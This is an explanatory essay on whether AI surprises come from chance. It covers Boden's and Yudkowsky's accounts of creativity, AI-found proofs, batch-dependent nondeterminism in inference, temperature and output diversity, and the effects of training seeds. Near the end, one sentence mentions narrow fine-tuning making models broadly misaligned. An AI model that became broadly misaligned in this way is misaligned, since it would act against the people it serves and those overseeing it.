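The philosopher Margaret Boden judged creativity by results. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, she wrote that a creative idea or object must be new, surprising and valuable. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) uses her criteria partly because people can apply them to a model without understanding its inner processes.

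Boden distinguished three ways for an idea to be surprising, each with its own kind of creativity:

| Why the idea surprises | Kind of creativity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It was unlikely | Combinational: joining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways | Comparing an atom to the solar system |
| It fits a familiar style, but nobody had noticed that it did | Exploratory: searching within a style's rules | A new portrait in a street artist's usual manner |
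| It seemed impossible | Transformational: changing the rules themselves | An idea that the old style made unthinkable |

Surprisal directly measures how unlikely an event was, and for move 37 it was 13.3 bits. Surprises from exploration are close to the kind Turing described, because the idea already followed from rules the observer knew. An idea that seemed impossible has infinite surprisal, because the observer gave it a probability of zero.

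Random choice makes unlikely combinations easy to produce, but Boden was unimpressed by them. A computer could go on pairing ideas "till Kingdom come", but that would be like shaking marbles in a bag. She thought a combination had value only if there was some intelligible link between its parts, though she allowed that chance may have caused a good one. Some art programs make random changes to their own rules, and the images often look as if they could not have come from their predecessors. These programs supply variety, as Ashby's Geiger counter did, but a person usually selects which images survive to the next round, because nobody has stated aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to apply them.

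In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a more exact account of why noise is not creative. Reporting a million-to-one quantum event takes about 20 bits, the same as reporting 20 coin flips, and neither strikes anyone as clever. He proposed that a creative surprise is an idea that ranks high in a person's order of preference but low in the order in which they would have searched. Before engines existed, an engineer would have been almost certain that a good vehicle is not on fire. The internal combustion engine broke that rule and moved the carriage, whereas pouring petrol into a carriage and lighting it breaks the same rule but only burns the carriage.

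On this view, a creative act is hard to predict in detail, but its quality is predictable. Suppose a spectator is 95 percent sure that a strong chess program will win, but thinks it is equally likely to play any of 20 moves next. The move has a surprisal of 4.3 bits, and the win has a surprisal of only 0.07 bits. A program that picks among 20 legal moves at random is just as hard to predict from move to move, but the spectator would expect it to lose.

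Yudkowsky's definition needs an agreed standard of quality, which exists for chess and engines. In art, as Boden says, values differ between cultures and change over time, so arguments about creativity are often arguments about value. The definition also depends on the observer, because an idea that comes late in a novice's search may come early in an expert's.

### Proofs that nobody expected

Mathematics has an agreed standard, since a computer can check a proof. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, from Anthropic, presented a method that the Exponential Time Hypothesis had ruled out. The method makes no random choices. It also counts all the solutions to a puzzle, although the refutation only required determining whether there is one. Anthropic formalised the result in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

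The algorithm was unexpected but far from arbitrary. A page of 3,000 characters, each drawn from 50 symbols, can take about 10⁵⁰⁹⁷ forms, and Lean would reject nearly all of them. The algorithm is a clear case of creative surprise by Yudkowsky's definition.

Boden's categories fit the 3-SAT algorithm less neatly. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) argued that these models could show combinational or exploratory creativity at most, because they rely on the distributions they were trained on. The 3-SAT algorithm obeys the ordinary rules of mathematics, which makes it exploratory, yet it did something that a well-known conjecture had ruled out. In a reply to Boden's essay, the AI researcher Alan Bundy explained why such borderline cases arise. When rugby's governing board changes the rules, it transforms the game but also explores a larger space of possible rules. The 2023 paper's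 conclusion therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines the space.

The result of the Lovelace Test is equally unsettled. The designer of a theorem prover can point to its rules of inference, but a language model contains no such list. In this case people do not fully understand even the output, since the paper is labeled as having "some parts" that humans understand. The model passes if its designer has to give an explanation that a person can follow, and fails if a record of the arithmetic is enough. If Bringsjord's added condition about search applies, both the model and every human mathematician fail.

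Expert observers have been surprised too. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had worked for several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. "Shock! Shock!" Knuth wrote, and praised the advance in "creative problem solving". He knew the problem well, so his surprise did not come from ignorance.

Even when a result is correct and unexpected, it may be unclear who deserves the credit. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. After 650 of its ideas failed, Sumner told it to try again. According to Anthropic, it then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60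 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey it. Sumner had contributed the problem and the instruction to try again. Samuel would have traced the result back to the people who built and trained the model, but none of them had chosen this bound as a goal.

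Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that thousands of mathematicians had signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. The 3-SAT paper lists Anthropic as its author, although according to its abstract, a Claude model discovered the result. A mathematician can sign the declaration and still accept that nobody foresaw the proof, because credit also depends on who did the work and who will take responsibility for it.

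Blackwell (2022), in *Coding or AI?*, agrees that random output is noise and "not a message from anywhere", but argues that creative surprise needs some random decision to be unexpected "by anybody". He had trained a language model on ten years of his own papers. At a low temperature it mostly repeated his phrases, but at higher temperatures it sometimes combined his ideas in ways he had not thought of, often with gaps in the logic. His own example does not meet his standard, because such a model's draws are normally pseudorandom and would not surprise someone with the seed. The proofs of 2026 do not show whether he is right about observers without the seed, since the models that found them presumably sampled their tokens.

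## What happens to surprise when the random draw is switched off

Blackwell claims that creative surprise needs a random decision. An easy way to test this is to set a language model to greedy decoding and see whether it stops surprising people. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so two people who send the same prompt should get the same text.

Even with the random draw switched off, a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation mainly to other people using the service at the same time.

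### Sums that depend on their order

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits. If a machine keeps three, then 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250, because it has no room for the rest of 1253.4. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, which is still too few for this pair of sums:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1 + 0 = 0.1

In the first sum, the computer has to store 10²⁰ + 0.1. The numbers it can store near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so it rounds to 10²⁰ and the 0.1 disappears. In the second sum, the two huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

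Language models usually run in a much coarser format, BF16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits. Just above 1, the values it can store are about 0.0078 apart. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1.

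### How other people's requests get in

Thinking Machines found that the calculations behind a model's answer normally don't depend on the order in which a graphics processor's cores finish. When it multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results matched to the last bit. The cores' unpredictable finishing order does make results vary in training, and it had been the usual explanation for varying answers as well.

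The order of the additions changes with the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When there are many requests, each core can add a whole sum from one end to the other. When there are few, this would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and then adds the subtotals. A busy server might add 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in that order on one core and get 1. A quiet server might give the 1 to one core and the two small numbers to another, and get 1.0078. Real sums have thousands of terms, and chips often carry extra digits while adding, but discrepancies arise in the same way.

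A discrepancy changes the text only if it changes which token is most probable. Yuan and colleagues recorded one such close call between two greedy runs on the same question:

| Token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have", by a margin of a hundredth of a percentage point, and from then on the two runs were continuing different texts.

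To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". Thinking Machines then replaced the arithmetic routines with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests there are, and all 1,000 texts came out identical.

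So the system drew no random numbers, genuine or pseudorandom. Someone with a full record of what the server was processing could have reproduced any of the 80 texts exactly. A customer has no such record, so to the customer "New York City" has a probability of 0.008 and a surprisal of 7 bits.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly texts drift apart once they differ. They ran 350 requests through a small Llama model one at a time, then ran them again at six per second so that they shared batches. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most differed again almost immediately.

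Identical calculations usually give identical results, but not always. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* reports that a rerun on one type of Nvidia chip exactly matched the original run at only 30 percent of positions. A single attention routine caused the differences, and turning it off made the reruns identical.

### Accuracy, length and the price of repeatability

Yuan and colleagues measured how these small errors affect test results. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. The table shows standard deviations across those settings on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. FP32 is a 32-bit number format with about seven decimal digits of precision.

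| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in FP32 | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) | Answer length in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, so an early discrepancy has more room to grow. The accuracy figures look worse than they are because the competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points. Even so, a researcher who ran one greedy pass on each of two machines could easily mistake the effect of a different graphics card for an improvement in the model.

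Repeatable output used to be much slower to generate. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing a repeatable answer could slow a batch of eleven from 931 tokens per second to about 415. They instead generate tokens the fast way, recheck them in blocks of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token whenever the recheck gives a different result. For more than half of the requests, the tokens always matched.

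The slowdown from batch invariance has since shrunk considerably. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant and that outputs vary because software switches between routines as the load changes. Detent fixes those choices in advance. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs. Without such a fix, a change of load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch invariance into its own system, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. Image generators have the same problem even with a fixed seed, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies no equivalent fix for them.

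### A repeatable text that nobody foresaw

Batch-invariant routines make possible the experiment that Blackwell's claim suggests. The 1,000 identical texts about Feynman were generated without random choices or influence from other customers. But nobody at Thinking Machines could have predicted the text word for word before the first run. The new routines made the second run predictable only to people who had seen the first.

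By a rough calculation, the variation between versions accounted for less than 1% of the surprise. If a well-informed reader guesses a 1,000-token text token by token and gets 1 bit of surprise per token on average, the whole text carries 1,000 bits. Choosing among 80 versions accounts for at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3, of those bits. Making the service repeatable removes that part and leaves more than 990 bits.

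Someone who has the parameters can also remove the remaining uncertainty about the output, but only by running the model. Repeatability lets a designer study a surprise afterwards. If an answer is strange, the designer can reproduce it exactly, change one thing and see whether it goes away.

### Temperature and novelty

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against repeatable models, and its subtitle calls variability the heartbeat of artificial cognition. If that is right, increasing randomness should make a model more surprising.

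A higher temperature must increase surprise in one sense, because it raises the average surprisal of each draw. But surprisal measures how unexpected the words are, and a story can use different words every time while keeping the same plot.

In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2-Chat 70B, now an old model, the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2. Thirty-six people each read five of 31 stories and rated them on five-point scales, comparing each with the story produced by greedy decoding.

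Across the full temperature range, novelty rose by about 0.6 points (0.31 per unit of temperature), and the stories became about 0.5 points harder to follow. The researchers found no clear effect on how typical the stories were or how well their sentences held together. They also generated 100 stories at each temperature and compared them by computer. Stories generated at higher temperatures were not much further from the greedy story than those generated at lower temperatures.

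This was a small study of one prompt and one model, and the raters agreed only moderately. But a later benchmark is consistent with its result. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no discernible correlation between temperature and what it calls convergent creativity.

This happens partly because, at temperature 2, softmax weights each token by the square root of its probability at temperature 1. For example, a model completing "Time is a ..." might choose among one likely word, one less likely word, and a thousand words that make no sense.

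| Next word | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| river | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| weaver | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 senseless words together | 0.01 | 0.72 |

The higher temperature hardly makes the model more likely to choose "weaver". When it chooses a sensible completion, it still chooses "river" about three times in four. Most of the probability has gone to nonsense, because there are so many nonsensical completions. A cut-off such as top-k, which Peeperkorn and colleagues set at 50, removes much of the nonsense but does not give the model any new sensible words to choose from.

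### Fifty answers to the same question

The choice of time and rivers comes from a much larger study. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 questions with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and had each model answer each question 50 times at temperature 1. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

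In 79 percent of cases, the 50 answers that one model gave to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Raising the temperature to 2, with a cut-off called min-p that discards any token much less probable than the leading one, still left 61.2 percent of pairs above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

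Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think these numbers exaggerate the sameness. Two answers to the same question share a topic, length and tone, which raises their similarity score even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still scored above 0.8. The models' answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than a comparison with answers to unrelated questions suggests.

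Neither study has a reliable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up on it because they suspected that most of the answers had come from language models. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of human writers might not do much better.

Their count of ideas is easier to interpret than the similarity scores. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river. A reader who knew these frequencies would get only 0.3 bits of surprise from another river, and 5.5 bits from a candle, which appeared in 17 of the 750 answers. The answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

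They could also shift the answers without changing the temperature. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48 percent of the answers they could classify. That share fell to about 35 percent when they told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would say and choose something else. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) compared how models continue a passage with how the training text continues it. Greedy decoding gave the least varied continuations, and random sampling gave more varied ones, though still less varied than the training text. The random draw can only produce variety that the model's probabilities already contain, and they contain less than the training text does.

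### Random letters before the answer

Chance can also enter before the model starts writing. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this on four small tasks in which a computer can check whether an output is original. In one, five "parents" have 500 "children" each, and the model has to name two children of the same parent and then the parent. It never sees the family tree, only 50,000 of about 1.25 million possible examples. The task stands in for wordplay, where a writer needs to have the punchline in mind before choosing the words that lead up to it.

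They scored a model as follows:

score = (different outputs that are correct and not in the training data) / (all outputs)

In one illustration, a model produces eight outputs. Three are wrong, two are copies from the training data and one repeats another output. Only the other two count, so the score is 2/8. The real tests used 1,024 outputs.

In one experiment, researchers put a meaningless string of ten random capital letters in front of each training example. They then gave the trained model new strings and used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The outputs were varied, and many were correct and original. Greedy decoding with these strings did as well as ordinary temperature sampling, and better in some settings. Without the strings, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored close to zero even with sampling, because it kept producing the same few outputs.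 Longer strings worked better than short ones.

This is good evidence that a model can produce something correct and new without choosing any token at random. It doesn't show that variety can arise without chance, because the ten random letters supply 47 bits of randomness. But anyone who types the same ten letters gets the same output.

Nagarajan and colleagues do not know why the method works, because the letters are unrelated to the examples they precede. They suggest that a model given a random string can settle on one idea at the start, while a model that samples has to keep many ideas open at every token. The method also needs special training, and it made no difference when they used it to summarise news articles.

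A cruder version works without that training, at least for opening words. In *Moir* (2026), an OLMo model with no prompt began more than 52 percent of its texts with the same token. After the researchers placed one random token in front, no opening token began more than 0.66 percent of the texts.

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses chance to choose between ideas. For a story, the model first lists the decisions it will have to make, such as the setting and the narrator. It then lists several options for the first decision, and a random number generator outside the model picks one. The model takes that choice into account when it lists options for the next decision, and the process repeats until it has a plan to write from.

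With 256 answers per question, this method gave 7.1 times as much variety as ordinary sampling from Claude Opus 4.8, counting only answers of nearly the same quality or better. When asked for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote several in the second person, which it did not do with any of the other methods tried. The gains persisted under greedy decoding, so the variety did not depend on drawing tokens at random.

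The method uses very little randomness. Six decisions with eight options each allow 8⁶, or 262,144, different plans, and picking one takes 18 bits. By comparison, sampling a 500-token story at half a bit per token uses 250 bits, most of which determine the wording. The arrangement is similar to Ashby's, in that chance picks from a list and something else ensures that the list contains good options.

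### Many attempts at one problem

Ordinary sampling has a clearer advantage when a system can make many attempts and check them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose a model that samples its answers has a 2 in 1,024 chance of succeeding on each attempt. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,024 attempts will succeed at least once about 86 percent of the time. A greedy model on a batch-invariant server would write the same answer 1,024 times, so if the first attempt fails, the rest will too.

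Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested four small Qwen3 models on five tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They drew 1,024 answers to each question at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer, and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. Average accuracy barely changed with temperature, but the models solved different hard questions at different temperatures. Pooling answers across temperatures raised the share of questions solved by 7.3 percentage points over a single temperature. For the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, the share rose from 60 to 73.3 percent.

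One of the hard questions asks how many times sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero between 0 and 2π. The model got it right twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. That difference could be due to chance, because if the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run with no successes would still happen about one time in seven. In a stronger test, the researchers drew 13,312 answers at one temperature, as many as 13 temperatures would have given them. The model solved no further problems, apart from a few where it guessed the right number without valid reasoning. So the variety of temperatures seems to have helped, not just the extra attempts.

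Wu and colleagues could check attempts against the correct answers. A system without those answers has to choose one of its attempts, often by taking the most common answer. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt keeps rising as the number of attempts grows. The system's ability to pick the correct attempt stalls, however, and past a certain point more attempts only increase its confidence in a wrong answer.

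## Whether the surprises come from chance during training

The model that gave 1,000 identical answers about Richard Feynman made no random draws while writing. But its parameters came from a training run, and training runs normally start from random weights and process their data in a random order. Someone who attributes the surprises to chance can therefore accept everything about greedy decoding and argue that chance entered earlier, during training. On this view, a fixed model surprises its designers only because its training was random and they could not know which model it would produce.

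### Training the same model hundreds of times

Large training runs are so expensive that developers seldom repeat one with a different seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used models small enough to train hundreds of times. In one task, they taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, changing only the seed.

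The smallest models all failed on the longer numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that got most of the sums right and one that got hardly any. A second task, counting, had 250 seeds at each size. With seed 93, accuracy jumped at a certain size, while with seed 205 it improved steadily. (One seed gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each of these curves is really a series of separate draws.)

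Strict marking can create such a gap. A model that gets each digit right 99 percent of the time will get all 40 right 67 percent of the time, but at 90 percent per digit, that falls to 1.5 percent. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues also scored each sum by its highest token surprisal, which changes gradually as a model improves. The models still formed two clusters.

Repeating this with large language models trained from scratch would have been too expensive, so the researchers took trained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained the models further. The new training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For each mixture, they trained 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model.

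| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Accuracy of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Nearly all close to 0 |
| 10% | One cluster close to 0, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the copies near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. The clusters at 10 percent also appeared when the researchers measured surprisal, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The models' ordinary training error formed a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only that number would have had no warning that some copies would fail the test completely.

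The chance of success usually changed gradually with model size. In the addition task, the share of models that scored above 20 percent rose steadily as the models grew, apart from a sudden rise between two and three layers. But the most common score jumped from low to high.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose every training run ends with an accuracy of either 10 or 90 percent, and increasing a model's size only raises its chance of reaching 90 percent. Two laboratories each train one model at every size.

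| Model size | Chance of success | Average accuracy | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 40% | 42% | 90% | 10% |
| 4 | 70% | 66% | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% |

The average climbs without a jump, but neither laboratory can see it. Laboratory A would report that the ability appears at size 3, and laboratory B would report size 5. About one laboratory in 13 would get 10, 90, 10, 90 and 90 percent, and might conclude that the ability appeared, disappeared and returned. In all these cases the defender of chance is right about the timing, because a different seed would have led the laboratory to report something different.

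When Zhao and colleagues widened their counting models, average accuracy first fell, because fewer runs succeeded, and then rose. The successful runs kept getting better as the models widened.

### Early, late or never

Seeds also affect when an ability appears within a training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The Pythia developers had saved many copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training.

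In their simplest test, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. After "1 ... 9 1 ... 8", for example, it should write 9. Some of the small models learned this early in training, some late, and some never. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models succeeded, and larger models learned sooner on average. But when the researchers tried several strings instead of one, only seven of the ten largest models got all of them right. On a harder task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, most models of about 124 million parameters fail.

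The ability usually appeared abruptly. The model gave the right token almost no probability for most of training, and then the probability rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues traced the change to the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much information each token receives from each earlier one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the matching place in the first copy of the string.

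To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers took the last checkpoint before it and ran it on the same text, replacing the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with the newer model's. They changed nothing else, and the probability the old model gave the right token rose most of the way to the newer model's level. So the old model already had most of what it needed to predict the token, and mainly lacked these attention patterns.

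Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for useful patterns on its own, which would explain why luck matters and why larger models have an advantage. If each head had a 5 percent chance of finding a certain pattern (again an invented figure), a model with 8 heads would find it 34 percent of the time, and one with 64 heads 96 percent of the time.

### Changing one weight

Changing the seed is a large change, since it alters every starting weight and usually the order of the data. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small a change could make two training runs diverge. They made two copies of an image-recognition network, changed one very slightly, and trained both on exactly the same batches with no other variation. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge.

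They measured the separation by blending the finished networks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters and L is the error on the training data, then

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

where α runs from 0 to 1 and sets the proportions of the blend. If the two networks each have an error of 0.1 and the worst blend has an error of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. A high barrier means that the networks have settled on solutions that cannot be mixed. Renumbering the units of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies were not just the same solution with its parts in a different order.

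The same small changes had much less effect when made only 0.5 percent of the way through training, and by the halfway point only very large changes made a difference. Pretrained models were far more stable, although longer pretraining made them less stable on some language tasks. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of early sensitivity. After a change of size 10⁻⁷, the two networks disagreed on a substantial share of their answers.

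But networks with very different parameters can still be about equally good. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained most of the Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues later used, and found that training went much the same way in all but two of the fifty runs. Those two were both at the largest size, and the training error had spiked in each. But models with different seeds often got different questions right. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds was about halfway between chance and perfect. If the four possible answers were equally common, two models would give the same answer to about five questions in eight. A designer could therefore have predicted how many questions a new model would get right much better than which ones.

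### What follows from a different seed

This evidence shows that seeds change the trained system, but not that designers could have foreseen the result if nothing had been random.

Suppose a developer announces before training that the random seed will be 93, and uses arithmetic that always adds numbers in the same order. Training then involves no chance, but the developer still can't tell from the seed whether the model will learn to add. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to train it. The developer is in the same position as someone who knows Rule 30 and wants to know the value of the centre cell after a million steps.

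The experiment with one changed weight supports the same conclusion. Kwok and colleagues removed the randomness from training, and the copies still diverged, so the sensitivity comes from the fixed procedure. This sensitivity makes training hard to predict whether the starting weights come from a die, a seed or a list someone typed in.

The defender can reply that an ordinary training run may already contain a source of genuine randomness, much like Ashby's Geiger counter, without anyone having installed it. The rounding differences that no seed controls can depend on the physical timing of graphics processors, and even tiny differences at the start of training can make two runs diverge. But no evidence suggests that models surprise people less when developers eliminate these rounding differences.

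The seed can account for only a limited amount of surprise. A run falls in either the upper or the lower cluster, so learning which one gives someone who knows the odds at most 1 bit of information on average. A 32-bit seed can lead to at most 4.3 billion different models, so an observer with unlimited computation who already had the code and the data would need no more than 32 additional bits to determine the whole model, whatever its size. The rest of the designers' surprise comes from what they could not calculate.

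Some surprises appear whatever the random seed, so the choice of seed can't explain them. The small network that added numbers using rotations around a circle generalised late with all five seeds its researchers tried, and several laboratories have seen narrow fine-tuning make different models broadly misaligned. Developers seldom train the largest models twice, so it is usually unknown whether those models' surprises depend on the seed. Another seed might have removed the gap that OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra's safety research, but nobody can tell without training the model again.

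### Where the seed picks the rule

Chance matters most clearly when the training data fit more than one rule. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could get this example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the main clause's auxiliary verb. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

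All the question examples in the training data fitted both rules. The six-layer models differed only in their seed. Most scored 100 percent on sentences where the two rules give different answers, but some scored 0, so they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. A designer who had tested one model and then retrained it with a new seed could have been badly surprised.

Even here, the training data and the model's depth determined which outcomes the seed could produce. The examples left both rules possible, and Zhao and colleagues could make the main-clause rule more likely by including more sentences with a clause nested in the middle among the training sentences that the models only had to copy. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent, which means they followed neither rule consistently.

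In the counting task, single-layer models counted almost perfectly up to the lengths they had seen in training, but none could count further at any width tested. With no successes in 250 seeds at a given width, the true success rate is very probably below about 1.2 percent. A lucky seed could still succeed, but adding layers was clearly more likely to work. The data mixture had a similar effect in the MMLU experiment, where almost no seeds succeeded at 5 percent and almost all did above 20 percent. A larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded consistently on the 10 percent mixture, on which the smaller model had succeeded with some seeds and failed with others.

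Baherwani and colleagues separated the two influences most clearly with an artificial task. The model reads 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit indicates whether the sum of three input bits is odd or even, and a hidden table, fixed for the whole run, determines which three. The models learned the table one row at a time, with long periods of no progress in between. Models trained with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times, but every model that solved the task had learned the same table.

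The models could learn any table with 8 input bits, but with 32 they had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps except the simplest tables, in which each output depends on one input bit or on all of them. The researchers also tried a cellular automaton in which each cell depends on three neighbouring cells, as in Rule 30. With rows of 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right three cells, the models learned almost at once.

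The type of network mattered too. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through fixed learned weights and has no attention heads, learned the hidden tables about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the automaton. A designer who wanted a different set of abilities would do better to change the data or the network than to keep retraining with new random seeds.

### Ashby's clicks in AlphaZero

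Ashby wanted a chess machine to use random clicks to generate moves its designer would not have considered, and to keep or discard them based on their results. AlphaZero's training used chance in much the same way.

For each position, AlphaZero's network gives every legal move a probability. During training, a search then makes 800 trials, returning most often to moves that the network favours or that have turned out well. A move that the network has learned to dismiss may get no trials, and then nothing can correct the network's opinion. AlphaZero's designers therefore added noise at the start of each search:

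probability used = 0.75 × network's probability + 0.25 × noise

The noise is a random set of shares that add up to 1, and a few moves usually get most of the total. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.0001 and the noise gives it a share of 0.2, the search uses a probability of about 0.05. If all the moves look equally good otherwise, this raises the number of times the search tries the move from zero to about 40. The search drops the move if it turns out to be bad, but if it turns out to be good, the network learns to give it a higher probability next time.

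AlphaZero needed variety in its games. Without noise or some other random choice of moves, a fixed network would keep playing the same game and learn only from that. But a program can also get variety without randomness. Chess has 20 legal opening moves, for example, so a program could favour each in turn over 20 games. This is harder later in the game, because most positions never come up twice and the program would only try the first move on its list. It would need a rule that turned the position and the game number into a choice without favouring any particular kind of move, and that rule would effectively be a pseudorandom generator.

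Recent systems apply Ashby's plan to computer programs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic checker scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49 (7 × 7).

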